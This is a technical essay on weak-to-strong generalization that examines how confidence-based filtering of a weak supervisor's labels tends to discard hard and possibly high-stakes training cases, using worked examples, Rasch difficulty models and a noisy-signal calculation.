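# Filtering Weak Labels and the Loss of Hard, High-Stakes Training Cases

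## Weak supervision, label filtering and the argument against it

Machine-learning models usually learn a task from labelled examples, such as a question with its answer or two chatbot replies with the better one marked. Weak supervision means training on labels from a source that makes mistakes, such as hurried annotators, a rule of thumb or a smaller model. Engineers accept the mistakes because correct labels are expensive, and for some tasks nobody can supply them. A common precaution is to filter the labels by scoring each one for reliability and dropping those that score poorly before training.

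One objection to filtering is that it may discard mostly difficult cases, since labels tend to score well on easy ones, and the discarded cases may include those where a mistake does the most damage. This objection matters most for the AI safety problem of how people can train systems more capable than themselves. Developers train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the outputs they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. They may not be able to when the output is a million lines of intricate code, and their ratings then become weak labels.

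### The weak-to-strong experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) proposed a way to use existing models to study the problem. A small model, the supervisor (some papers say "teacher"), stands in for the human, and a much larger model, the student, stands in for the superhuman system.

The researchers first split a dataset in two. They fine-tune the small model on one part with correct labels, which means they continue training a model that has already learned from a large body of text. This model, the supervisor, then labels the other part without seeing the answers, and its predictions are the weak labels. The researchers fine-tune the student, a copy of the large model, on the weak labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tune a second copy on correct labels for the same cases. The second copy's score, the "strong ceiling", represents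 what the large model can do under perfect supervision. All scores come from separate test cases with known answers.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student beats its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test cases right, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that reproduces its supervisor's answers exactly, including the errors, scores 0. The PGR can fall below 0 when the student does worse than its supervisor, and it can exceed 1. It is unstable when the copy scores only a point or two above the supervisor, because the student's gain is then divided by a very small number.

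Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4 family models spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language-classification datasets, even very weak supervisors gave a PGR above 0.2, and for the largest students it often exceeded 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models (models that predict which of two replies a person would prefer), it was usually about 0.1. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, later repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the scores made one possible.

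### Why wrong labels do damage

Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so if the errors follow a pattern, the student can learn it. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. On the reward-model data, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Students also matched the supervisor's predictions more often than the supervisor was right, which can happen only if they reproduce some of its errors. PGR would have been about 5 percentage points higher on the reward-model data and about 15 higher on the language tasks if the researchers had stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only by using the correct answers.

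Students do not automatically copy their supervisor's errors, and larger students agreed with those errors less than smaller ones did. The kind of error matters as well as the number. In one test, Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on a model's internal representation of science questions. When the wrong labels came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's features, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers flipped the same share of labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

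Li and Cai (2026) formalize this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for linear students and squared error. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their two-dimensional example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

This complicates the case for filtering but does not defeat it. Removing a wrong label helps a lot if the student would have learned the mistake, but very little otherwise. Nobody training on weak labels knows in advance which errors the student would learn, but the supervisor's confidence can help identify which labels are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that the supervisor's confidence matched how often it was right. Keeping only the confident labels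 should then leave a training set with a smaller share of errors.

### Three filters

A confidence filter scores each weak label using one of several methods and keeps the label if the score passes a threshold.

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the supervisor's answers are. If the supervisor gives answer $k$ to question $x$ with probability $p_k$, the entropy is

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

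Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one answer and largest when the answers are equally likely. Some models output the probabilities directly. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, instead estimate them by asking the same question several times with the answer options reordered or the wording changed. If five versions of a question produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the entropy (in natural logarithms) is 1.05. Five different answers would give 1.61. Guo and Yang set the threshold at the median entropy and keep the more certain half of the questions.

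Self-consistency looks only at the most popular answer. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, have the supervisor answer each question ten times with written-out reasoning, take the commonest answer as the label, and define confidence as

$$\text{Confidence} = \frac{N_{\text{answer}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

so that an answer which turns up seven times in ten has a confidence of 70%. Entropy and self-consistency usually move together but can part ways. Six votes for one answer and four for a single rival give the same self-consistency as six votes and four scattered singles, while the entropy is 0.67 for the split vote and 1.23 for the scattered one.

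Filtering labels by agreement between supervisors requires no confidence score. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) test a baseline that keeps a label if two independent supervisors give it. This catches mistakes that only one supervisor makes, but not mistakes they share. Li and Cai prove that disagreements show how the supervisors' errors differ but do not reveal the error they have in common. Confidence scores have a similar weakness, since a supervisor can be consistently and confidently wrong.

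### Gains and disappointments

Guo and Yang published some of the earliest results in favour of filtering. They used four pairs of open models that are now old, and four benchmarks: HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), the commonsense part of ETHICS (moral judgements) and GSM8K (school mathematics). On every benchmark, the weak labels became steadily less accurate as entropy rose, so lower entropy indicated better labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for one pair, with Llama2-7B as supervisor and Llama3-8B as student.

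| Benchmark | Supervisor | Student, no filter | Student, filter, equal-sized set | Student, filter, full set | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 80.1 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| MMLU | 40.4 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 60.9 |
| ETHICS | 79.0 | 60.5 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 12.6 |

Across all four pairs, training on the full filtered set beat training without a filter in 14 of 16 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one (MMLU with a Mistral-7B student, where accuracy dropped from 50.9% to 45.8%). The biggest gains came on ETHICS, where unfiltered training had left every student worse than its supervisor, and most of the gain there came from closing that gap.

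Asking each question several times multiplies the training examples, so Guo and Yang also report results for a filtered set cut back to the original size. But even that set contains reworded prompts that the unfiltered baseline lacked, so some of the gain may come from the rewording rather than the filtering. The scores are also averages over whole test sets, which can rise while accuracy on the hardest questions falls.

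Other attempts at filtering worked less well. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. EleutherAI used simple classifiers on the student's internal activations to find labels that looked wrong, and dropped the 10% that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. Students trained this way did worse than students given ordinary weak-to-strong training.

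More recent work suggests that the benefit of filtering depends heavily on the score used to select labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether a label is correct, using labelled data from a related benchmark. With a one-billion-parameter supervisor and a 13-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks was 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 75.1% with the supervisor's most confident ones, 76.7% with the agreement filter and 80.9% with the trained network. Correct labels gave 81.2%. Filtering by confidence was therefore barely better than random selection, while the trained network nearly matched correct labels. They list an "implicit easy-first curriculum" among the reasons for their filter's success, which is in tension with the idea that favouring easy cases must do harm.

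A training method can use confidence without discarding the uncertain cases. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on confident weak labels, and reached a best PGR of 0.23 on chat-preference data; the agents reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trains on the more confident half of the data first and then continues on all of it. Another, which scored 0.75, keeps only half the data but favours labels of middling uncertainty. These results may not generalise well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' most effective method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet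 4 with its production training infrastructure.

### What a filter changes

An example shows what these results leave out. A supervisor answers ten questions, six easy and four hard, ten times each. The filter keeps a question's label if at least eight of its ten answers agree.

| Question | Difficulty | Weak label | Answers that agree | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | correct | 10 | yes |
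| 2 | easy | correct | 10 | yes |
| 3 | easy | correct | 9 | yes |
| 4 | easy | correct | 9 | yes |
| 5 | easy | wrong | 8 | yes |
| 6 | easy | correct | 6 | no |
| 7 | hard | correct | 8 | yes |
| 8 | hard | correct | 5 | no |
| 9 | hard | wrong | 6 | no |
| 10 | hard | wrong | 3 | no |

Purity is the share of retained labels that are correct. Filtering raises it from 70% (seven of ten) to 83% (five of six). Coverage is the share of cases of a given kind that filtering keeps. Here it is 83% for easy questions (five of six) and 25% for hard ones (one of four). The difficulty shift is the resulting change in the mix of easy and hard questions. Hard questions fall from 40% of the original set to 17% of the filtered one.

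Raising the threshold to nine would increase purity to 100% but leave no hard questions. Someone who looked only at purity would call that an improvement. The filter also discards two correct labels, one of them on a hard question, and at the threshold of eight it keeps one confident but incorrect label.

### The argument in four premises

The objection to filtering is a chain, and each link can hold or fail separately:

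1. A supervisor's confidence falls as the difficulty of the case rises.
2. A threshold on confidence therefore removes hard cases at a higher rate than easy ones.
3. A student trained without the removed cases is worse at hard cases than it would otherwise be.
4. The removed cases include those where errors cost most.

Shi and colleagues make much of this argument, up to the loss of ability on hard questions. To remedy that loss, they propose having the partly trained student relabel the discarded questions. The claim about high stakes goes beyond their argument.

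Showing that the supervisor's confidence falls as cases get harder requires a measure of difficulty that is not derived from that confidence. Otherwise, the claim is true by definition. It also matters who finds a case hard, because people, the supervisor and the student may each struggle with different cases.

Lower average confidence on hard cases does not guarantee that a confidence threshold will remove more of them than easy ones. For example, a supervisor might be 80% confident on every easy case, 95% confident on the half of hard cases that it misreads without noticing, and 30% confident on the other half. Its average confidence on hard cases is only 62.5%, yet a 90% threshold keeps half of them and none of the easy ones. The relevant evidence is the share of cases kept at each level of difficulty, at the thresholds people actually use.

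Whether training on filtered weak labels makes a student worse depends on the comparison. In an invented example, a student answers 50% of hard test questions correctly before any fine-tuning, 48% after training on filtered weak labels, 45% after training on all the weak labels, and 60% after training on correct labels. The student trained on filtered labels scores 3 points higher than it would with all the weak labels, 2 points lower than with no fine-tuning, and 12 points lower than with correct labels.

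For an engineer who has only weak labels, the choice to filter depends on how training on the filtered set compares with training on the unfiltered set. A comparison with training on correct labels shows how much the student might gain from better supervision of the hard cases, and a comparison with no training shows whether the filtered set reduces ability the student already had. A fair test must also use training sets of the same size, because filtering removes examples and a student may do worse for that reason alone. It must also report accuracy on hard cases separately, because overall accuracy and PGR don't show it.

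Accuracy, and any PGR computed from it, gives every error the same weight, so neither measures how much harm the errors do. Testing the last premise requires estimating how harmful an error would be in each case, independently of how hard the case is, and then checking whether high-stakes cases are over-represented among those the filter removes. Finding that some high-stakes cases were removed is weak evidence, since any filter that discards half of a large dataset will discard a few. But losing a few could be enough to increase the total harm. If filtering prevents twenty errors that each do one unit of harm and causes one error that does a hundred, the student's accuracy improves but the total harm from its errors rises by eighty units.

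## What makes a case hard, and for whom

Three of the four premises are about hard cases, and "hard" can mean at least four things. A case can be hard for the supervisor, which then often labels it wrongly. It can be hard for the student, or for people. It can also be uncertain for everyone, because the available information does not determine the answer.

A confidence filter uses only the supervisor's answers, so "hard" in this argument means hard for the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor is bad at long multiplication but knows every capital city. A filter on its confidence will drop the multiplications and keep the capitals, even if the student or a schoolchild finds the capitals harder. Difficulty for the student matters later in the argument, because a student that already handles the dropped cases loses little without them. Difficulty for people matters directly only when a person is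 the supervisor.

Most studies don't measure how hard a case is for the model that supplies the labels. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares five earlier studies of how training on easy or hard material affects models. Two defined difficulty by human measures alone, two combined human and model measures, and one used model measures alone. Even a measure built from models' answers may describe an average over many models rather than the one that supplies the labels.

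### The Rasch model

Exam designers often use the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch devised, to put respondents and questions on one scale. Each respondent has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $\beta$, and the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It approaches 100% for a respondent far above the question's level and zero for one far below. To fit the model, a researcher collects a grid of right and wrong answers from many respondents and finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain it. The grid contains no confidence scores, so the resulting difficulties can be used to check the first premise independently.

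In this example, a weaker supervisor has ability 0, a stronger supervisor has ability 1.5 and a student has ability 3. The table gives each one's chance of correctly answering each of three questions.

| Question | Difficulty | Weaker supervisor | Stronger supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 73% | 92% | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 5% | 18% | 50% |

Question 2 is hard for the weaker supervisor and fairly easy for the student. If each supervisor's confidence equalled its chance of being right, a filter with a 60% confidence threshold would drop the weaker supervisor's label for question 2 and keep the stronger supervisor's.

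The questions have the same order of difficulty for all three respondents, because the Rasch model assumes a single order for everyone. If people and AI models did share one order, it would hardly matter whose difficulty a study measured, because human ratings would rank questions in the same order as the supervisor's error rate.

### Models and people rank questions differently

Kordi and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to language models instead of people. They used existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that scored models on standard tests, for six datasets: ARC (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (varied tasks that are hard for language models) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries). Each dataset had between 756 and 12,032 questions and results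 from more than 4,300 models. The researchers estimated question difficulty separately for each dataset and sorted its questions into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest.

The difficulty ranking barely depends on which models the fit includes. Fits that used a random quarter of the models gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.998. Two newer Qwen3 models that were not in the fit also scored lower as the bins got harder.

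The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare this ranking with human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question or answer. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The highest value was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, followed by 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Most were much lower, and some were negative. In MATH, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models, and in MMLU-Pro longer answers tended to go with easier questions (−0.28). The 0.56 is doubtful, because a caption in the paper's appendix describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative.

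A third-grade ARC question is about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It falls in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. By contrast, a postgraduate question about depositing thin films falls in the easiest tenth of its dataset.

These comparisons may exaggerate the gap between people and models. School grade and answer length are crude proxies for difficulty. A long answer, for example, may be tedious rather than hard. The MATH questions all come from the dataset's hardest level, so their difficulty for people varies less. A better test would use people's error rate on each question.

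In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on four exams whose question difficulty had been measured with real test-takers. For example, more than 300 medical students had answered each question from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models and compared the resulting difficulty ranking with the human one.

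| Exam | Rank correlation between models and people | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solve | Easiest third for people: share that most models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Models solve many questions that people find hard but rarely fail ones that people find easy. The low correlation on medical questions is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly all the models solved about three quarters of those questions, which leaves little difference in difficulty to rank.

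Other studies comparing what people and models find hard report anything from a gap to close agreement. *RIDE* (2025) reports a gap between human ratings of competition mathematics and models' error rates. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) fitted separate Rasch models to people and language models and found a correlation of 0.61 on questions about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), but results varied by question type. On programming exams, *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) found a strong rank correlation of 0.866 between the pass rates of AI models and students. However, the p-value of 0.012 implies that there were few problems, and the models did much better than the students on several of the harder ones.

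Asking a model how hard a question is does not solve the problem. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that experts' labels of easy, medium and hard matched how well American pupils did on mathematics questions. But models' predictions of the share of pupils who would succeed had correlations of between −0.139 and 0.137 with the real figures. Such predictions are also a poor guide to a model's own mistakes. In Li and colleagues' study, models rated a question they failed as harder than one they passed only 56% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. These were ratings of difficulty for students, which differ from the confidence scores a filter uses.

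A filter that keeps the cases a model supervisor finds easy therefore does not necessarily keep the ones people call easy. With medical questions, it might keep most of the ones medical students find hardest. Someone inspecting the filtered set could conclude that it still had plenty of hard cases, even if the filter had removed nearly all the cases the supervisor found hard.

The most direct measure of how hard a case is for a supervisor is the supervisor's success rate on it. On a benchmark with known answers, a researcher can have the supervisor answer each question many times and count how often it is right. The self-consistency score in Shi and colleagues' filter can't replace this measure, because a supervisor that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a self-consistency of 100% and a success rate of zero.

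A ranking averaged over many models is probably a better substitute than human ratings, but models also differ from one another. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama2-7B answered 71% of the medical questions correctly but only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions, while Phi3 scored 84% and 77%. Mathematics would therefore be much harder than medicine for Llama2-7B as a supervisor, but only slightly harder for Phi3.

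### Other reasons for low confidence

A supervisor can be unsure of a label because the case is hard, but also because it is ambiguous or badly posed. A hard case, in the sense used here, has a right answer that can be determined from the available information, but the supervisor often misses it and a more capable one would do better. Greater ability does not help with the other cases, because they have no single right answer.

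The Rasch model cannot make this distinction. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer always rises towards 100% with ability, so a question on which even the most able respondents disagree gets a high difficulty. *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (2017) treats disagreement among annotators as a sign of difficulty, so it gave ambiguous sentences high difficulty values. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) gives an example in which annotators had to decide how two sentences were related. Many chose "contradiction" and many chose "neutral", so the item counted as very hard for people.

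A mislabelled case has a wrong label, but the case itself may be easy. A filter should remove wrong weak labels. Errors in a benchmark's answer key cause a different problem, because they make an easy question look hard when capable models are marked wrong for answering it correctly. Kordi and colleagues checked for this by reviewing samples from the hardest bins. In GSM8K they found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of the bin and too few to explain the ranking.

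*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes rare cases, which belong in the dataset but have few others like them, from outliers, which do not belong, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits. Seedat and colleagues suggest that outliers are candidates for removal, while rare cases may be a reason to collect more data.

They also tested 13 methods of scoring how hard a training example is, mostly on image datasets they had deliberately altered. The methods were better at finding randomly changed labels and unrelated images than at finding rare cases or plausible mistakes, such as a car labelled as a truck. None of the scores can be used to tell which kind of hardness a dataset contains. Entropy and self-consistency have the same limitation, since we can't tell from a single number why the supervisor is unsure.

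### Four uncertain labels

Suppose the supervisor must label a forty-step proof as valid or invalid. If it judges each step correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, it gets every step right only 45% of the time, so it should not be very confident about the whole proof. But the proof is either valid or invalid, and everything needed to decide is on the page. The difficulty comes from the supervisor's limits rather than from any ambiguity in the proof, which is the kind of difficulty the argument depends on, and dropping the case may deprive the student of a useful training example.

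Suppose a user asks a chatbot to "clean up" a paragraph. One reply corrects the spelling, the other rewrites the paragraph, and the supervisor must choose the better one. Careful raters might split evenly because the request is ambiguous. A single label would teach the student an arbitrary preference, so dropping the case loses nothing. The case could still be worth keeping if the label recorded the split, or if one reply were a clarifying question.

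A rare disease, by contrast, can be hard to diagnose for a supervisor that has seen few cases but easy for someone who knows the signs. A specialist who saw a young adult with liver trouble, a tremor and brownish rings around the corneas would suspect Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The inexperienced supervisor might divide its probability between Wilson's disease and several more common conditions. The filter would then drop the case even if the supervisor's top answer was correct, and the student would lose one of the few examples available. The difficulty of a diagnosis is separate from the harm that missing it would do.

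Finally, a question might ask when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:00 and travels at 80 km/h, without giving the distance. Any arrival time given as a label would be arbitrary. Dropping the question loses nothing if arrival times are the only labels allowed. But if "cannot tell" is allowed, the question has a correct answer, and dropping it removes an example of when not to guess.

Counting every case a filter drops overstates the loss, because some of those cases were useless for training with the labels available. A fair measure of coverage on hard cases would exclude them.

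### Cases beyond the supervisor's reach

A case is beyond reach when the supervisor's label is no better than a guess. With $k$ equally likely answers, a guess is right with probability $1/k$. If the supervisor is right with probability $p$, the case is beyond reach when $p \le 1/k$, and merely hard when $p$ is low but above $1/k$. A single label is either right or wrong, so $p$ has to be defined over repeated answers to one question or answers to a group of similar questions.

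A label that is only slightly better than a guess still carries information. If a supervisor is right 55% of the time on 1,000 two-option cases, about 550 labels will be correct. If the errors are random, a student may still learn the right pattern, as students did in Burns and colleagues' test with randomly flipped labels. At 50% accuracy, the labels carry no information about the answer. Below 50%, they are misleading, and the wrong labels may pass the filter if the supervisor is confident in them.

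Dropping a merely hard case therefore discards a weak but real signal. For a beyond-reach case, keeping the supervisor's label would not help, though the question might be useful with a better label from another source. The choice between filtering and training on everything thus depends mainly on how much the student can learn from the merely hard cases.

Which cases are beyond reach depends on the supervisor. The basic Rasch model makes no allowance for guessing, but a common extension for multiple-choice questions adds a minimum chance of success $c$:

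$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

With four options, $c$ is 0.25. On question 3 in the earlier example, the weaker supervisor would then be right 29% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the stronger one 39% of the time. Kordi and colleagues tried versions with a guessing term but found the estimates unstable, because difficulty and guessing can each explain the same pattern of answers. Some easy questions came out as "guessable" with high difficulty values. The researchers used the basic model instead, so their bins rank questions by difficulty but do not show where guessing begins.

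Average scores do not show this either. In one experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the supervisor solved fewer than 5% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. A score of 5% could mean that the supervisor has a small chance of solving every problem, or that it reliably solves one problem in twenty and cannot solve the rest.

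## Why supervisors are more confident on easier cases

If a supervisor is well calibrated at every level of difficulty, its average confidence at each level equals its success rate there, so the first premise follows from the definitions. The second premise also depends on how the confidence scores spread around those averages, which we can calculate with a simple model.

### A supervisor with a noisy signal

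A question has two possible answers, A and B, that start out equally likely. The supervisor sees a number $x$ drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. The mean is $+d$ if the answer is A and $-d$ if it is B. When $d$ is large, the two curves barely overlap and the question is easy. When $d$ is 0, they coincide and $x$ carries no information about the answer.

The supervisor compares how likely its signal would be under each answer:

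$$\frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)} = \frac{e^{-(x-d)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+d)^2/2}} = e^{2dx}$$

Because the answers started out equally likely, this ratio is also the odds in favour of A. The supervisor picks A if $x$ is positive and B if it is negative. If it knows $d$, its confidence in its choice is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2d|x|}}$$

The same signal therefore justifies more confidence on an easier question. With $x = 1$, confidence is 98% when $d = 2$ and 73% when $d = 0.5$.

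A filter with a threshold of 0.9 keeps a label when the odds are at least 9 to 1, so $2d|x|$ must be at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$, which means $|x| \ge 1.099/d$. As $d$ shrinks, this cutoff moves outwards while the signals themselves cluster closer to zero. The share of labels the filter keeps is

$$r(d) = \Phi\!\left(d - \frac{1.099}{d}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-d - \frac{1.099}{d}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first term counts correct labels and the second counts wrong ones.

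| $d$ | Labels correct before filtering | Cutoff for $\lvert x\rvert$ | Labels kept | Kept labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.55 | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.10 | 47.9% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 2.20 | 4.8% | 92.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | none | 0% | – |

The filter removes nearly all the hard cases even though this supervisor is perfectly calibrated. Of 1,000 questions at $d = 0.5$, the supervisor labels 691 correctly, but the filter keeps only about 45 of those labels. It drops the rest because the supervisor's signal on them was too weak to justify 90% confidence.

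The assumption that the supervisor knows $d$ is generous. A supervisor that misjudges difficulty will be miscalibrated by different amounts on easy and hard cases, which will change the retention rates.

### The retention rule

The filtered set's mix of difficulties depends on the original mix and on the retention rate at each level. If a share $q(d)$ of the original cases has difficulty $d$, the share after filtering is

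$$q'(d) = \frac{q(d)\,r(d)}{\sum_k q(k)\,r(k)}$$

The denominator is the share of the whole dataset that the filter keeps, and dividing by it makes the new shares add up to 100%. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions at each of the four levels in the table. The filter keeps 932, 479, 48 and 0, or 1,459 in all. The easiest level grows from 25% of the set to 64%, the next grows from 25% to 33%, and the level at $d = 0.5$ shrinks from 25% to 3%.

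The mix of cases depends only on the ratios between retention rates, so a filter that kept half as many cases at every level would produce a smaller set with the same proportions. Raising the threshold to 0.99 changes those ratios. The filter then keeps 80% of cases at $d = 2$, 10% at $d = 1$ and about 2 in 100,000 at $d = 0.5$. Cases at the easiest level are now eight times as likely to be kept as cases at the next level, up from about twice as likely at the old threshold.

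### A better filter has the same effect

Filtering can remove most hard questions even if the confidence score perfectly separates correct labels from wrong ones. If a supervisor labels 1,000 easy, 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard questions and gets 95%, 50% and 5% of them right, a filter that keeps only the correct labels, and all of them, will keep 950, 500 and 50. The share of labels that are correct rises from 50% to 100%, but hard questions fall from 33% of the set to 3%.

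A perfect filter's retention rate at each level is simply the supervisor's success rate there. For an imperfect filter, let $a$ be the success rate at some level, $t$ the share of correct labels that the filter keeps, and $f$ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. Then

$$r = a\,t + (1-a)\,f = f + a\,(t - f)$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same at every level and $t$ is larger than $f$, retention rises with the success rate, and it rises faster when the filter is better at separating correct labels from incorrect ones. The next table compares three filters that each keep 1,500 of the same 3,000 questions.

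| Filter | Easy kept | Medium kept | Hard kept | Correct labels among the hard | Purity | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ($t = f = 50\%$) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 50% | 33% |
| Good ($t = 80\%$, $f = 20\%$) | 770 | 500 | 230 | 40 | 80% | 15% |
| Perfect ($t = 100\%$, $f = 0$) | 950 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 3% |

These figures support the second premise but weaken the case for the third. The perfect filter has the lowest coverage of hard questions and the most correct labels on them. It removes 950 wrong answers, which harms the student only if it could have learned something from them. A large difficulty shift is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own. The signal model describes a more harmful kind of loss. At $d = 0.5$, a perfect filter would keep 69% of the labels and the confidence filter keeps 5%, so most of the labels that confidence filtering removes are correct.

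The example uses open-answer questions because lucky guesses on them are rare. If each question had two options, a perfect filter would also keep the half of a supervisor's guesses that happened to be right. With success rates of 95%, 75% and 50%, from easiest to hardest, hard questions would still make up 23% of the filtered set.

### Trading purity for coverage

An engineer who wants more hard cases can set a quota for each difficulty level. Suppose the training set must contain 1,500 questions, with 500 from each level. Only 50 correct hard labels exist, so even if a score ranked the labels perfectly, the other 450 hard questions would have wrong labels and purity would drop to 70%. With a quota of 150 hard questions in a set of the same size, 100 labels would be wrong and purity would be 93%. Taking just 50 questions from each level would keep purity at 100% and the levels equal, but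 it would shrink the set to 150.

Real labels may pose a greater problem, because the ones a filter rates as reliable can be less accurate on hard cases. Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied their trained network to labels from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty ratings. In the easiest band, about 80% of the labels that the network rated as reliable were correct. In the two hardest bands, it rated 51 labels as reliable, and about 10 of them were correct. Filling a quota in those bands would have required using lower-ranked labels, which were probably even less accurate.

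Demanding a guarantee of purity also costs coverage. In a chess experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 puzzles with known answers to find a threshold at which at most 10% of the retained labels would be wrong. For each threshold they took the observed error rate $\hat r$ among the $n$ puzzles above it and added a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one:

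$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, which the researchers set at 10%. The lowest threshold that passed left about 474 puzzles. With that many, the margin is 4.9 percentage points, so the observed error rate had to be at most about 5% to certify a limit of 10%. The same threshold kept 16.1% of new puzzles. This guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but the researchers had tried 3,000. When they corrected for this, no threshold qualified.

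Under the formula, a separate guarantee for each difficulty level requires many cases with known answers. Even with no errors, the margin stays above 10 points until $n$ reaches 116, so an engineer would need at least 116 hard cases that have known answers and pass the filter. These are difficult to collect when the filter passes few hard cases.

Besides their entropy filter, which discards uncertain labels, Guo and Yang tested a method that keeps every label but gives uncertain ones less weight in training. When five versions of a question all produce the same answer, each label gets a weight of 1. When they produce five different answers, each gets 0.2, so even the most uncertain questions retain some influence. In 16 tests comparing the full versions of the two methods, filtering had higher overall accuracy in 10, weighting had higher overall accuracy in 5, and one was a tie.

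### Confident mistakes on hard cases

Some questions are hard for a supervisor because they look easy. For example, if a question resembles a famous puzzle but changes a detail, the supervisor can give the famous answer every time. In the signal model, a trick question is one where $x$ comes from the wrong curve. If the supervisor believes that $d = 2$, the filter keeps 93% of its labels on such questions, and more than 99% of those are wrong. These questions count as hard because the supervisor almost never gets them right, but it is as confident on them as on the easiest ones.

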